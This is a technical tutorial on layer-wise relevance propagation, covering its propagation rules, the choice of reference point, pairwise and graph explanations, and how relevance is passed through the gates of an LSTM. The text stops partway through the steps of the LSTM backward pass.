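# Relevance propagation for recurrent, graph, similarity and unsupervised models

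## How relevance propagation explains a feed-forward classifier

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a trained neural network. It takes the number that the network computed for one input, such as the score for "rooster" on one photograph, and divides it among the parts of the input, here the pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, which is positive if the pixel is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and researchers have since used it on text, audio and medical data. LRP can expose models that reach good results for bad reasons. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a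 well-known case in which a competition-winning image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

Relevance propagation was originally designed for plain feed-forward classifiers. Recurrent networks, graph networks, similarity models and clustering all need changes to the procedure, and readers need to understand the original version to follow those changes.

### The forward pass and the score to explain

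A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a set of neurons. For a given input every neuron takes one numerical value, its activation. In the most common design a neuron $k$ computes its activation from the activations $a_j$ of the layer below:

$$a_k = \max(0, z_k), \qquad z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$$

The weight $w_{jk}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. The bias $b_k$ does not depend on the input. The operation $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the rectifier, or ReLU. Each product $a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. Everything below depends on $z_k$ being a sum of these contributions.

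The last layer has one neuron per class. Most classifiers then apply a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. LRP normally starts from the class score before the softmax, because the probability of one class also depends on the scores of all the others. One can start from any class. If the network has labelled a picture wrongly, for example, one can start from the correct class and look for any parts of the picture that supported it.

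### Conservation, and why it is not enough

The backward pass sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron equal to its score $f(x)$. Each neuron $k$ then splits its relevance $R_k$ into messages $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ to the neurons below, and each neuron $j$ adds up the messages it receives:

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare this to Kirchhoff's first law for electric charge: what flows into a node flows out again. If both equations hold everywhere, the total relevance is the same in every layer, and at the input

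$$\sum_i R_i = f(x).$$

This is conservation. It lets a reader treat a relevance of 1 under a score of 5 as a fifth of the score.

Requiring the scores to add up to the output is a weak constraint, though. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give two absurd explanations that satisfy it. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, whatever the picture shows, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method, LRP, which they define as a set of constraints with many admissible solutions. For a linear classifier, they construct a division in which the scores still add up but every input takes the sign of the output, so no input can count as evidence against it. Whether an explanation is informative depends on the propagation rule, the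 formula that fixes the messages.

### Three rules for a linear layer

The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in the proportions of the forward pass:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

A neuron gets a large share of the relevance if it was strongly active and strongly connected to a relevant neuron. The activation function does not appear in the formula because, once $R_k$ is known, the shares depend only on the contributions to the sum.

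LRP-0 can produce useless relevances when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9.9. Their sum is 0.1, so the rule assigns them relevances of 100 and −99, which add up to 1, as they should.

LRP-epsilon pushes the denominator away from zero with a small constant of the same sign as $z_k$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

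The $\epsilon$ rule is for layers where contributions may cancel. It reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose inputs were weak or contradictory. A larger $\epsilon$ leaves only the most prominent factors in the explanation.

The other common remedy is LRP-gamma, which the later literature credits to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It multiplies every positive weight and bias by $1+\gamma$ and leaves the negative ones unchanged. If $\hat w_{jk}$ and $\hat b_k$ are the resulting values, the rule is

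$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\hat b_k + \sum_i a_i\,\hat w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

The LRP-$\gamma$ rule is meant for the lower convolutional layers of image networks, where the positive or negative effect of a single pixel is hard to determine and LRP-0 produces noisy maps. Setting $\gamma = 0$ recovers LRP-0. As $\gamma$ grows, negative contributions have less effect on how relevance is divided, and in the limit they have none.

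In practice, people use different rules for different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for the very top of an image network, LRP-epsilon for the fully connected layers and the topmost convolutions, and LRP-gamma or a similar rule for the convolutions below. For convolutional networks on text, Arras and colleagues report that LRP-epsilon with a small $\epsilon$ works well.

The LRP-gamma formula relies on activations never being negative, which ReLU guarantees, because only then does a positive weight mean a positive contribution. For layers with signed inputs, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use a version that boosts the positive products $a_j w_{jk}$ rather than the positive weights. They warn that the denominator can then come close to zero if $\gamma$ is too small. For example, if a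 neuron has positive contributions totalling 1, negative ones totalling −3, and no bias, the denominator at $\gamma = 2$ is $3 \cdot 1 - 3 = 0$. This cannot happen in an active ReLU neuron without bias, because its positive contributions outweigh the negative ones, but it can happen with other activation functions.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases:

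$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 3x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad f = 2h_1 + h_2$$

For the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, the hidden activations are $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 3$, and the output is $f = 2 + 3 = 5$.

The backward pass starts with the output, 5. The two hidden neurons contributed 2 and 3 to it, so LRP-0 gives them relevances of 2 and 3. The neuron $h_1$ received 3 from $x_1$ and −2 from $x_2$, a sum of 1, so its relevance of 2 splits into $\tfrac{3}{1}\cdot 2 = 6$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac{-2}{1}\cdot 2 = -4$ for $x_2$. The neuron $h_2$ received 1 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 and 2. Adding the messages to each input gives $R_1 = 6 + 1 = 7$ and $R_2 = -4 + 2 = -2$, which sum to the original 5.

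The table repeats the last step with the other rules and keeps LRP-0 at the output. The value $\epsilon = 1$ is far larger than usual so that its effect is visible.

| Rule between inputs and hidden neurons | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| LRP-epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ | 3.75 | −0.5 | 3.25 |
| LRP-gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 4 | 1 | 5 |

LRP-0 and LRP-gamma both conserve the output exactly, but they disagree about whether $x_2$ raises or lowers it. Setting each input to zero in turn tests their scores. Without $x_2$, the output rises from 5 to 7, which matches the −2 from LRP-0. Without $x_1$, the output falls from 5 to 2 because $h_1$ switches off. The 4 from LRP-gamma is much closer to this drop of 3 than the 7 from LRP-0. So neither rule is more accurate for both inputs, even in this small network.

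### Where relevance goes missing

The row for LRP-epsilon sums to 3.25 instead of 5. Without biases, a neuron with sum $z_k > 0$ passes on only the fraction $z_k/(z_k+\epsilon)$ of its relevance. In the example, $h_1$ passes on half of its relevance of 2, $h_2$ passes on three quarters of its relevance of 3, and the stabiliser absorbs the remaining 1.75.

Biases have a similar effect. If $h_2$ has a bias of 1, then $h_2 = 4$ and $f = 6$. Under LRP-0 the relevance of $h_2$ is 4, of which $x_1$ gets 1, $x_2$ gets 2 and the bias gets 1. The relevance of the inputs still sums to 5, while the output is 6. Arras and colleagues describe the bias as an extra neuron with constant activation 1. It receives relevance like any other neuron, but it has no connections to lower layers, so it can't pass that relevance on to the inputs. With a bias of −1 instead, the output is 4 and the relevance of the inputs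 still sums to 5, which exceeds the output.

Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be spread over the neuron's inputs. This restores the total, but it credits the inputs with a contribution the bias would make without them. It seems cleaner to leave the bias's share undistributed and account for the gap. Anyone implementing LRP can add up the relevance that the biases and stabilisers absorbed in each layer. If that does not explain the whole difference between the output and the summed scores, there is a bug.

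### Gradient × Input and deep Taylor decomposition

Gradient × Input is a simpler attribution that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. In the bias-free example the derivatives are $2\cdot 3 + 1 = 7$ and $2\cdot(-1) + 1 = -1$, and the products are 7 and −2, the same as LRP-0. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write each relevance as an activation times a factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$, and show that under LRP-0 the factors obey the same recursion as the derivatives in a ReLU network. Applying LRP-0 in every layer of such a network therefore gives the same result as Gradient × Input. It also has the gradient's main defect, which is that in deep networks the gradient changes erratically between nearly identical inputs.

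The equality depends on the ReLU. A single neuron that computes $\tanh(x)$ outputs about 0.995 at $x = 3$, and LRP-0 assigns all of that to the input. Gradient × Input gives about 0.03, because the curve has flattened out and its derivative is close to zero. Recurrent networks often use tanh, so the two methods can give different results for them even where no gate is involved.

Deep Taylor decomposition justifies the rules by deriving them from Taylor expansions. A Taylor expansion approximates a function around a reference point by a sum with one term per input, each the slope at that point times the input's distance from it. If the function is zero at the reference point, the terms divide its value among the inputs. This works poorly for a whole deep network because gradients are noisy and the nearest point where the function is zero is often an image that looks the same as the original.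 Montavon and colleagues instead make a separate expansion for each neuron. Their framework treats a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant, and an active ReLU neuron is linear, so the expansion has no higher-order remainder. The choice of reference point determines the rule. Shrinking the lower-layer activations almost to zero gives LRP-0, shrinking them less gives LRP-epsilon, and moving those with positive weights further than the rest gives LRP-gamma. The framework's weakness is that the supposed constant varies with the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that this dependence is diluted enough to ignore, though ignoring it remains an unproven approximation.

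### Checking an explanation against the model

The removal test, or pixel-flipping, deletes inputs in order of relevance, starting with the highest, and records the model's output after each deletion. A faster drop in the output means the explanation better identified the inputs the model used.

A steep early fall can mislead, however. Samek and colleagues compared methods on two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The output fell fastest at first under Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path to the input, but then levelled off. In one example, removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the class score but left the picture looking almost intact, because the method had identified the pixels to which the network was most sensitive and missed much of the object. With LRP, the output fell more steadily and kept falling until the class evidence had disappeared. LRP was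 also much faster, producing about 204 explanations per second on VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients.

Most of the evidence for LRP comes from tests of this kind. Binder and colleagues note that LRP has consistently high faithfulness across several architectures, but that the mechanisms behind it are still not sufficiently understood. Good results on image classifiers therefore do not guarantee good results on a model with a different structure.

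### Models outside the original rules

The rules above need layers, and they need each neuron to be a sum of contributions from below. Four types of model break one of these conditions:

- Recurrent networks with gates, such as the LSTM, multiply one neuron by another, and a product has no summands to divide in proportion.
- Graph neural networks take the graph's connections as input at every layer instead of only at the first, so the same input multiplies into the result again and again.
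- Similarity models score two inputs by the dot product of their representations, so a feature of one input counts only together with features of the other.
- Clustering and anomaly detection often use models such as k-means or kernel density estimation, which do not come as neural networks and have no layers to propagate through.

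## Choosing what to explain when the output is not a class score

A class score is convenient to explain because it is a single number, zero roughly separates evidence for the class from evidence against it, the network that computes it already has layers, and dividing it among single features usually makes sense. Other models may lack one or more of these properties, so anyone explaining them has more to decide. No propagation rule makes up for a bad decision about which number to explain, what zero means for that number, whether there are layers to send relevance through, or whether to score features singly, in pairs or in longer chains.

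### Which number to explain

LRP starts from one number, but many models output several. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model of convection. The network outputs three variables, so one must either explain each output separately or explain a single number computed from all three. For large weather models, researchers often explain one summary, such as the mean over a region. This takes less computation than explaining every output, but opposite effects on different outputs can cancel in the summary.

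The choice of what to explain matters even for a classifier. Samek and colleagues explained the score for "passenger car" on a picture that also showed a locomotive, and both vehicles contributed to the score. They then explained the log-odds of the class, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other classes, and the locomotive's relevance became negative. The locomotive is evidence for a competing class, so it makes "passenger car" less probable even though it raises the raw score.

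For a regression model, which predicts a quantity such as a price, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) recommend in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that the prediction be explained in its original unit, after undoing any rescaling used in training. If the price is in dollars, a relevance of 50 then means 50 dollars. They warn against explaining a yes-or-no question instead, such as whether the price $P$ exceeds 1000. The functions $P$, $\tanh(P-1000)+1000$ and $P^2/1000$ all cross 1000 at the same point, so they give the same classifier, but at $P = 1100$ their values are 1100, about 1001 and 1210. An explanation of the classifier therefore can't show how much of the price each feature accounts for.

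### What zero means

A price also has a zero, but people rarely want to know why a price is not zero. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, as 3 times its area in square metres minus 4 times its distance from the centre in kilometres. A flat of 60 m² at 5 km gets a price of 160. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

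where $\tilde{x}$ is the reference point, the input from which contributions are measured. The table explains the same prediction from three reference points.

| Reference point | Its price | Area | Distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features zero | 0 | 180 | −20 | 160 |
| Average flat: 80 m², 10 km | 200 | −60 | 20 | −40 |
| Another flat: 70 m², 2.5 km | 200 | −30 | −10 | −40 |

Changing the reference point from zero to the average flat reverses the signs of both contributions. The flat's area raises its price compared with having no area, but lowers it compared with the average. Both explanations are correct, but only the second helps an owner who wonders why the flat is cheaper than most.

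The last row shows that a reference price alone does not determine the explanation. Both comparison flats cost 200, but distance from the centre counts in favour of the flat in one comparison and against it in the other. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over several reference points with the chosen output, which makes the result less arbitrary but takes more computation.

The effect is just as large in real applications. Higgs and colleagues describe a network that Mamalakis and colleagues trained to predict global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. When the prediction was explained relative to 0°C, the tropics and subtropics received most of the credit, which mainly reflects sunlight and the greenhouse effect. Relative to the 1850–1880 average, the explanation for 2022 highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans. All the contributions were small when the baseline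 was a projected 2025 only 0.3°C warmer.

Gradient × Input and LRP both rely on reference points, but these are easy to overlook because the user doesn't choose them. Gradient × Input uses the all-zero input. Standardising the inputs by subtracting their means makes zero the average input, so the same model can get different attribution scores before and after standardisation. LRP's Taylor justification uses a separate reference point for every neuron, so there is generally no single input that a user could inspect as the baseline for the prediction.

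The choice of reference point also affects explanations of classifiers. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tested attribution methods on medical data with different reference points. With the same classifier and attribution method, replacing the all-zero input with a counterfactual, a similar input without the features behind the decision, cut false positive attributions by up to 15% on one data set.

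### Giving LRP a reference value

Letzgus and colleagues use a small auction to show how an explanation depends on the reference value. Two bidders offer 1100 and 900, and the model outputs the higher bid. Relative to zero, both bidders deserve credit, since either bid alone would have brought a high price. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all orders of adding the features, gives them 650 and 450. If the seller won't accept less than 1000, the quantity to explain becomes the profit of 100 above that minimum, and the bidder at 900 gets no credit.

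Subtracting 1000 from the bias of the output neuron corrects the output but leaves the explanation essentially the same, because the 1000 stays with the bias instead of reaching the inputs.

Letzgus and colleagues propose two better methods. In retraining, they train a copy of the network to predict the difference from the reference value, and freeze the output bias so that the copy can't learn the shift just by changing that bias. Restructuring rewrites the last two layers without changing what the network computes, and works when these are a ReLU layer followed by a linear one.

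In the auction, the maximum of two positive bids is exactly

$$\tfrac12\max(0,x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12\max(0,x_1-x_2)+\tfrac12\max(0,x_2-x_1).$$

The three hidden activations are 2000, 200 and 0, so the neuron for the bidders' common level contributes 1000 to the output and the neurons for their difference contribute only 100. Restructuring subtracts a reference activation $\tilde a_j = \max(0, a_j - t)$ from each activation $a_j$, with $t$ chosen so that the reference activations alone would produce the reference value. In effect, each activation counts only up to $t$. Here $t = 100$, the activations count as 100, 100 and 0, and the first two neurons contribute 50 each. LRP has no rule for a ReLU with a number subtracted from it, so the method replaces each such neuron with three ordinary ones that add up to the same value:

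$$\max(0,z)-\tilde a = \max(0,z-\tilde a)+\max(0,-z)-\max(0,\tilde a - z).$$

The next table shows the example worked through with LRP-gamma, in the limit where negative contributions have no effect. This rule matches the Shapley value when the reference is zero.

| Explanation | Bidder at 1100 | Bidder at 900 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP against zero | 650 | 450 | 1100 |
| Same scores, 500 subtracted from each | 150 | −50 | 100 |
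| Same scores, scaled down | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| LRP after restructuring | 77.5 | 22.5 | 100 |
| Shapley value of the profit | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Restructuring moves the scores in the right direction but still assigns almost a quarter of the profit to the losing bidder. Letzgus and colleagues found a similar outcome in experiments on five small data sets. Measured against Shapley values, the average squared error was about 22% lower with restructuring than with simple scaling, and about 17% lower with retraining. That is a useful gain, though it measures agreement with another attribution method.

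They also restructured a network that estimates age from photographs. For a 96-year-old, the whole face was relevant when they used age 10 as the reference, but mainly the area around the eyes was relevant when they used age 80.

An explanation of a retrained model may not hold for the original, as their own molecular example shows. They retrained SchNet, a graph neural network that predicts the energy of molecules, with a reference energy taken from molecules that have only single bonds. The new explanations were much easier to read, because relevance moved from the atoms to the bonds. Both networks were about equally accurate, with mean errors of 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. But when the researchers stretched one bond in a molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46.

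### Whether the model has layers

Restructuring and LRP both need a layered network. Clustering and anomaly-detection models without layers can be explained by training a network to imitate the model or by neuralization, which rewrites the model as an exactly equivalent network. An imitation can differ from the original, as the retrained SchNet did, so the exact rewrite is preferable where one exists. Where none exists, some methods, such as the Shapley value, need only the model's outputs. However, according to Letzgus and colleagues, computing the Shapley value exactly is infeasible for most problems with more than 15 or 20 inputs.

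### Single features, pairs or chains

Even with layers and a sensible zero, scores for single features can add up to the wrong total. A function $f$ is homogeneous of degree $p$ if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t^p$. Differentiating $f(tx) = t^p f(x)$ with respect to $t$ and then setting $t = 1$ gives Euler's theorem:

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = p\,f(x).$$

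If a function is positively homogeneous of degree $k$, its Gradient × Input scores add up to $k$ times its output. A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, so its scores add up to the output. A dot product has degree 2 in its two inputs taken together, so its scores add up to twice the output. For example, the dot product of $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ is $1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 = 4$, but each of the four features gets a score of 2, for a total of 8. The squared distance also has degree 2. Between the same two points it is 2, and its scores add up to 4.

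The degree depends on which inputs are being explained. If the second vector is fixed, the dot product has degree 1 in the first, and the scores of the first vector's features do sum to 4. Graph neural networks have the same ambiguity. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that such a network multiplies by the graph's connections once in each of its $T$ layers. Without biases, the output has degree 1 in the initial node features and degree $T$ in the connections. Node scores can therefore add up correctly, but they don't show whether a node matters by itself or because of its connections.

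A simple fix is to divide every score by $p$. For the dot product, this gives each feature a score of 1 and the correct total of 4, but it doesn't show which features interacted with each other. For example, the similarity models $x_1x'_1 + x_2x'_2$ and $x_1x'_2 + x_2x'_1$ both output 2 when every feature equals 1, and both give every feature a score of ½ after halving. But the first model matches features in the same position, while the second matches features in different positions. If the features stood for words in two sentences, these would be different reasons to call the sentences similar.

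Some outputs can be divided exactly among the input features. The squared distance from a point to a fixed cluster centre, for example, is a sum with one term per feature. Gradient × Input, with the input measured from the centre, gives twice each term, so halving the result recovers the terms.

When features interact, we can instead expand the function into terms for groups of features. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) does this for dot products of neural representations that are homogeneous of degree 1, using a Taylor expansion at a point very close to zero. Each first-order term contains the other input's representation, which is almost zero there, so these terms vanish along with the constant. This leaves the whole score in terms for pairs of features, one from each input. For the dot product of $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, the pair of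 first features gets 2, the pair of second features gets 2, and the mixed pairs get 0. By the same reasoning, the output of a graph network with $T$ layers splits into terms of $T$ connections each, which GNN-LRP organises as walks through the graph.

The drawback of computing interactions is the number of scores, since $d$ features can form $d^p$ ordered groups of $p$. It makes sense to check first whether anyone needs to know the interactions.

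Neither repair is exact for a model that combines terms of different degrees. The function $x_1x_2 + x_1$ equals 2 at $(1,1)$, where Gradient × Input sums to 3, and 4 at $(1,3)$, where it sums to 7. No single constant corrects both sums. Biases cause the same problem because they are terms of degree 0.

### What conservation leaves open

The scores should sum to the difference between the output and the reference value, and Letzgus and colleagues suggest checking this on a copy of the network with its biases set to zero. A failure points to a bug or a mistake about the degree, but passing is weak evidence that the total is divided correctly. Multiplying any set of scores by a suitable constant makes them pass. Subtracting an equal share of the reference value from every score also makes them pass, but on one data set this method's error was about 47 times that of random scores with the same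 total.

Conserving the output still leaves freedom in how to divide it. In the auction, LRP-0 gives the whole 1100 to the higher bidder, while the version of LRP-gamma above gives the bidders 650 and 450, and both conserve the output exactly. A product allows even more freedom. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the resulting 2 can go to the signal, to the gate, or half to each.

A Taylor derivation ties each share of the output to a derivative, which rules out spreading the output evenly regardless of what the model does. It doesn't determine whether to use LRP-0 or LRP-gamma, because both rules have such a derivation.

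Explanations of similarity scores can be tested on a task where the correct explanation is known. Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, so they knew which pairs of digits should receive relevance. They compared Hessian × Product, the pairwise counterpart of Gradient × Input, with BiLRP, their pairwise extension of LRP. Both methods conserve the score in a network without biases, but Hessian × Product produced spurious negative scores, and BiLRP with a small positive $\gamma$ matched the ground truth more closely.

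However, ground truth also depends on the choice of zero. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small models built so that their attributions are known, defines those attributions relative to a baseline, which is zero by default. Higgs and colleagues had the exact equations of the Lorenz-63 system and still needed separate standards for sensitivity, for attribution from an implicit zero and for attribution from a chosen baseline. Apart from one LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions, the attribution methods' magnitudes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the standard of their own family, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's. Because these standards come from the physics, a mismatch can also mean that the network has learned the wrong dynamics. The mismatches were largest in the stable regions, where the network's forecasts were more accurate.

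For most real models, the remaining option is a removal test, which is more complicated for regression. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, notes that deleting important features from a regression model can move the prediction up or down, so it measures the absolute change. Deleting a feature also requires choosing a value to replace it, which is another choice of reference point. In weather data, physical laws tie the variables together, so changing one alone can create an impossible state. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically coherent groups of variables together.

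## Sending relevance through the gates of an LSTM

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network that reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one element at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. At every step it multiplies signals by gates, so anyone explaining its output has to decide how to divide the relevance of each product between the gate and the signal. LSTMs were a standard choice for text and speech when researchers worked out the rules below, mostly between 2017 and 2019.

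### The cell and its three operations

At step $t$ the cell receives the input vector $x_t$ and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$, and computes

$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{candidate}\\
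c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{cell output}
\end{aligned}$$

Training sets the weight matrices $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$, which are the same at every time step. The sigmoid $\sigma$ returns values between 0 and 1, tanh returns values between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component.

The cell state $c_t$ is the memory. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate sets how much of the memory passes to the cell's output $h_t$. $c_0$ and $h_0$ are usually zero. After the last step $T$, a linear layer computes the class scores from $h_T$.

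In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues reduce all this to three operations:

- Linear maps compute the weighted sums inside the gates and the candidate.
- Gated products multiply a gate by a signal. There are three per step: $i_t \odot g_t$, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$.
- Accumulation adds the retained memory to the new entry.

LRP's existing rules can handle every operation in an LSTM except the multiplications by the gates. Copying the cell once per time step turns the recurrent network into a feed-forward one, so LRP can propagate relevance back from the last step to the first. LRP-epsilon works for the linear maps. The cell state is a sum of two contributions, so LRP can divide relevance between them in proportion to their values. LRP passes relevance through the activation functions unchanged.

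### Four rules for a product

Let $a_g$ and $a_s$ be the values of the gate and the signal after their activation functions, and let $a_p = a_g a_s$ be their product. The task is to divide the product's relevance $R_p$ between the gate and the signal.

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, which is called the signal-take-all rule, or LRP-all. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) divides the relevance between the gate and the signal in proportion to their values (LRP-prop). *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a method that spreads a delayed reward over the earlier actions that led to it, splits the relevance equally (LRP-half). *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras,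 Osman and colleagues, 2019) compares these three rules and adds a proportional rule that uses absolute values (LRP-abs).

The last two columns of the table apply each rule to a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4. Their product is −0.2, and its relevance is also −0.2.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate, example | Signal, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 | −0.2 |
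| LRP-prop | $\dfrac{a_g}{a_g+a_s}R_p$ | $\dfrac{a_s}{a_g+a_s}R_p$ | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| LRP-abs | $\dfrac{\lvert a_g\rvert}{\lvert a_g\rvert+\lvert a_s\rvert}R_p$ | $\dfrac{\lvert a_s\rvert}{\lvert a_g\rvert+\lvert a_s\rvert}R_p$ | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| LRP-half | $\tfrac12 R_p$ | $\tfrac12 R_p$ | −0.1 | −0.1 |

All four rules conserve relevance, but LRP-prop gives the signal a positive score here, even though the signal alone makes the product negative. This happens because LRP-prop divides by the sum of the gate and the signal. The network never adds those two numbers, and their sum can be close to zero even when neither is small. On a sentiment model, Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 to keep LRP-prop numerically stable, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. In the example, a stabiliser of 0.2 would absorb two thirds of the relevance.

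Ordinary backpropagation is not a safe default for the products either, because Gradient × Input counts a gated product twice, as it does a dot product. Arras and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison of attribution methods by Ancona and colleagues used gradients for the product layers of an LSTM, and they consider its LRP results for recurrent networks inconclusive for that reason.

LRP-all gives the gate no relevance, but Arras and colleagues argued in the 2017 paper that the gate has already had its effect by the time the rule applies. If the product feeds into a sum, for example, halving the gate's value would halve the product's contribution to that sum and correspondingly reduce its $R_p$. LRP-all therefore treats a gate like a weight, which affects how much relevance a neuron gets without getting any itself. The analogy is imperfect because a weight is the same for every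 input and a gate is not. Whether that matters depends on how much information the gates of a particular model carry.

Shapley values also offer a reasonable argument for LRP-half. A product is zero when either factor is zero, so each factor's Shapley value, measured from zero, is half the product. *MambaLRP* (2024) uses this equal split for the output gate of Mamba, a more recent type of sequence model. For standard LSTMs, however, LRP-all did much better than the other three rules in the tests by Arras and colleagues.

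### The Taylor argument for LRP-all

Deep Taylor decomposition offers a reason to give the gate nothing, which depends on where the product can be zero. Arras and colleagues model the relevance of the product as

$$\hat R_p(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,\kappa,$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the weighted sums before activation, and the constant $\kappa$ makes the model equal the actual relevance at the actual input.

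The expansion needs a reference point at which $\hat R_p$ is zero. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so the product vanishes only where $\tanh(z_s) = 0$, which means $z_s = 0$. The nearest such point leaves the gate alone and moves only the signal, to $(z_g, 0)$. The two first-order terms there are

$$R_g = \sigma'(z_g)\cdot\tanh(0)\cdot\kappa\cdot(z_g - z_g) = 0,$$

$$R_s = \sigma(z_g)\cdot\tanh'(0)\cdot\kappa\cdot(z_s - 0) = \sigma(z_g)\,z_s\,\kappa.$$

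The gate's term is zero because two of its factors are zero. It would still be zero at a more distant reference point, because $\tanh(z_s) = 0$ at every zero of the function.

The signal's term is only approximate, however, because it contains $z_s$ where the function contains $\tanh(z_s)$. The term is 8% too large for $z_s = 0.5$ and about twice as large as it should be for $z_s = 2$. The higher-order terms make up the difference. If the signal has an identity activation or an active ReLU, these terms vanish and the expansion gives exactly LRP-all. For a tanh signal, the expansion justifies giving the gate no relevance, but the amount the signal receives follows from requiring conservation.

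Of the three products in a standard LSTM, the approximation is exact for the forget gate's, because that gate multiplies $c_{t-1}$ directly, with no tanh in between. It introduces error only in the input and output products, and the error is largest when their signals are saturated.

The same reasoning counts against the equal split. The Shapley value compares the actual gate with a gate of zero, which a sigmoid gate can't reach for any finite input.

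Arjona-Medina and colleagues have a Taylor argument for LRP-prop too, but it seems much weaker. They expand the product of two positive factors $x_1$ and $x_2$ around the point $(a, a)$. The first-order terms are $a(x_1 - a)$ and $a(x_2 - a)$. As $a$ approaches zero, their ratio approaches $x_1 : x_2$, but the terms themselves also approach zero. For factors of 0.5 and 4 and $a = 0.01$, they are about 0.005 and 0.04, while the product is 2. Almost all of the product comes from the second-order term, which belongs to both factors jointly. The rule splits the product between the factors using the ratio of the first-order terms, which together make up about 2% of it. Arras and colleagues accordingly list LRP-all as the only one of the four rules with a deep Taylor derivation.

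The argument for LRP-all treats $\kappa$ as constant, which is the usual unproven approximation in deep Taylor decomposition, and requires a signal that can be zero. Some redesigned LSTM cells use a sigmoid for the signal as well as the gate. A sigmoid is never zero, so no reference point exists for these cells.

### The backward pass in order

The formulas below give the full procedure with LRP-all for the products. They apply to each memory cell separately, and $R(\cdot)$ is the relevance of a quantity.

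1. Set the relevance of the chosen class to its score, and divide it among the components of $h_T$ with LRP-epsilon.
2. Starting with $t = T$, pass $R(h_t)$ through the output product. The output gate gets nothing, and $\tanh(c_t)$ gets everything and hands it on to $c_t$.
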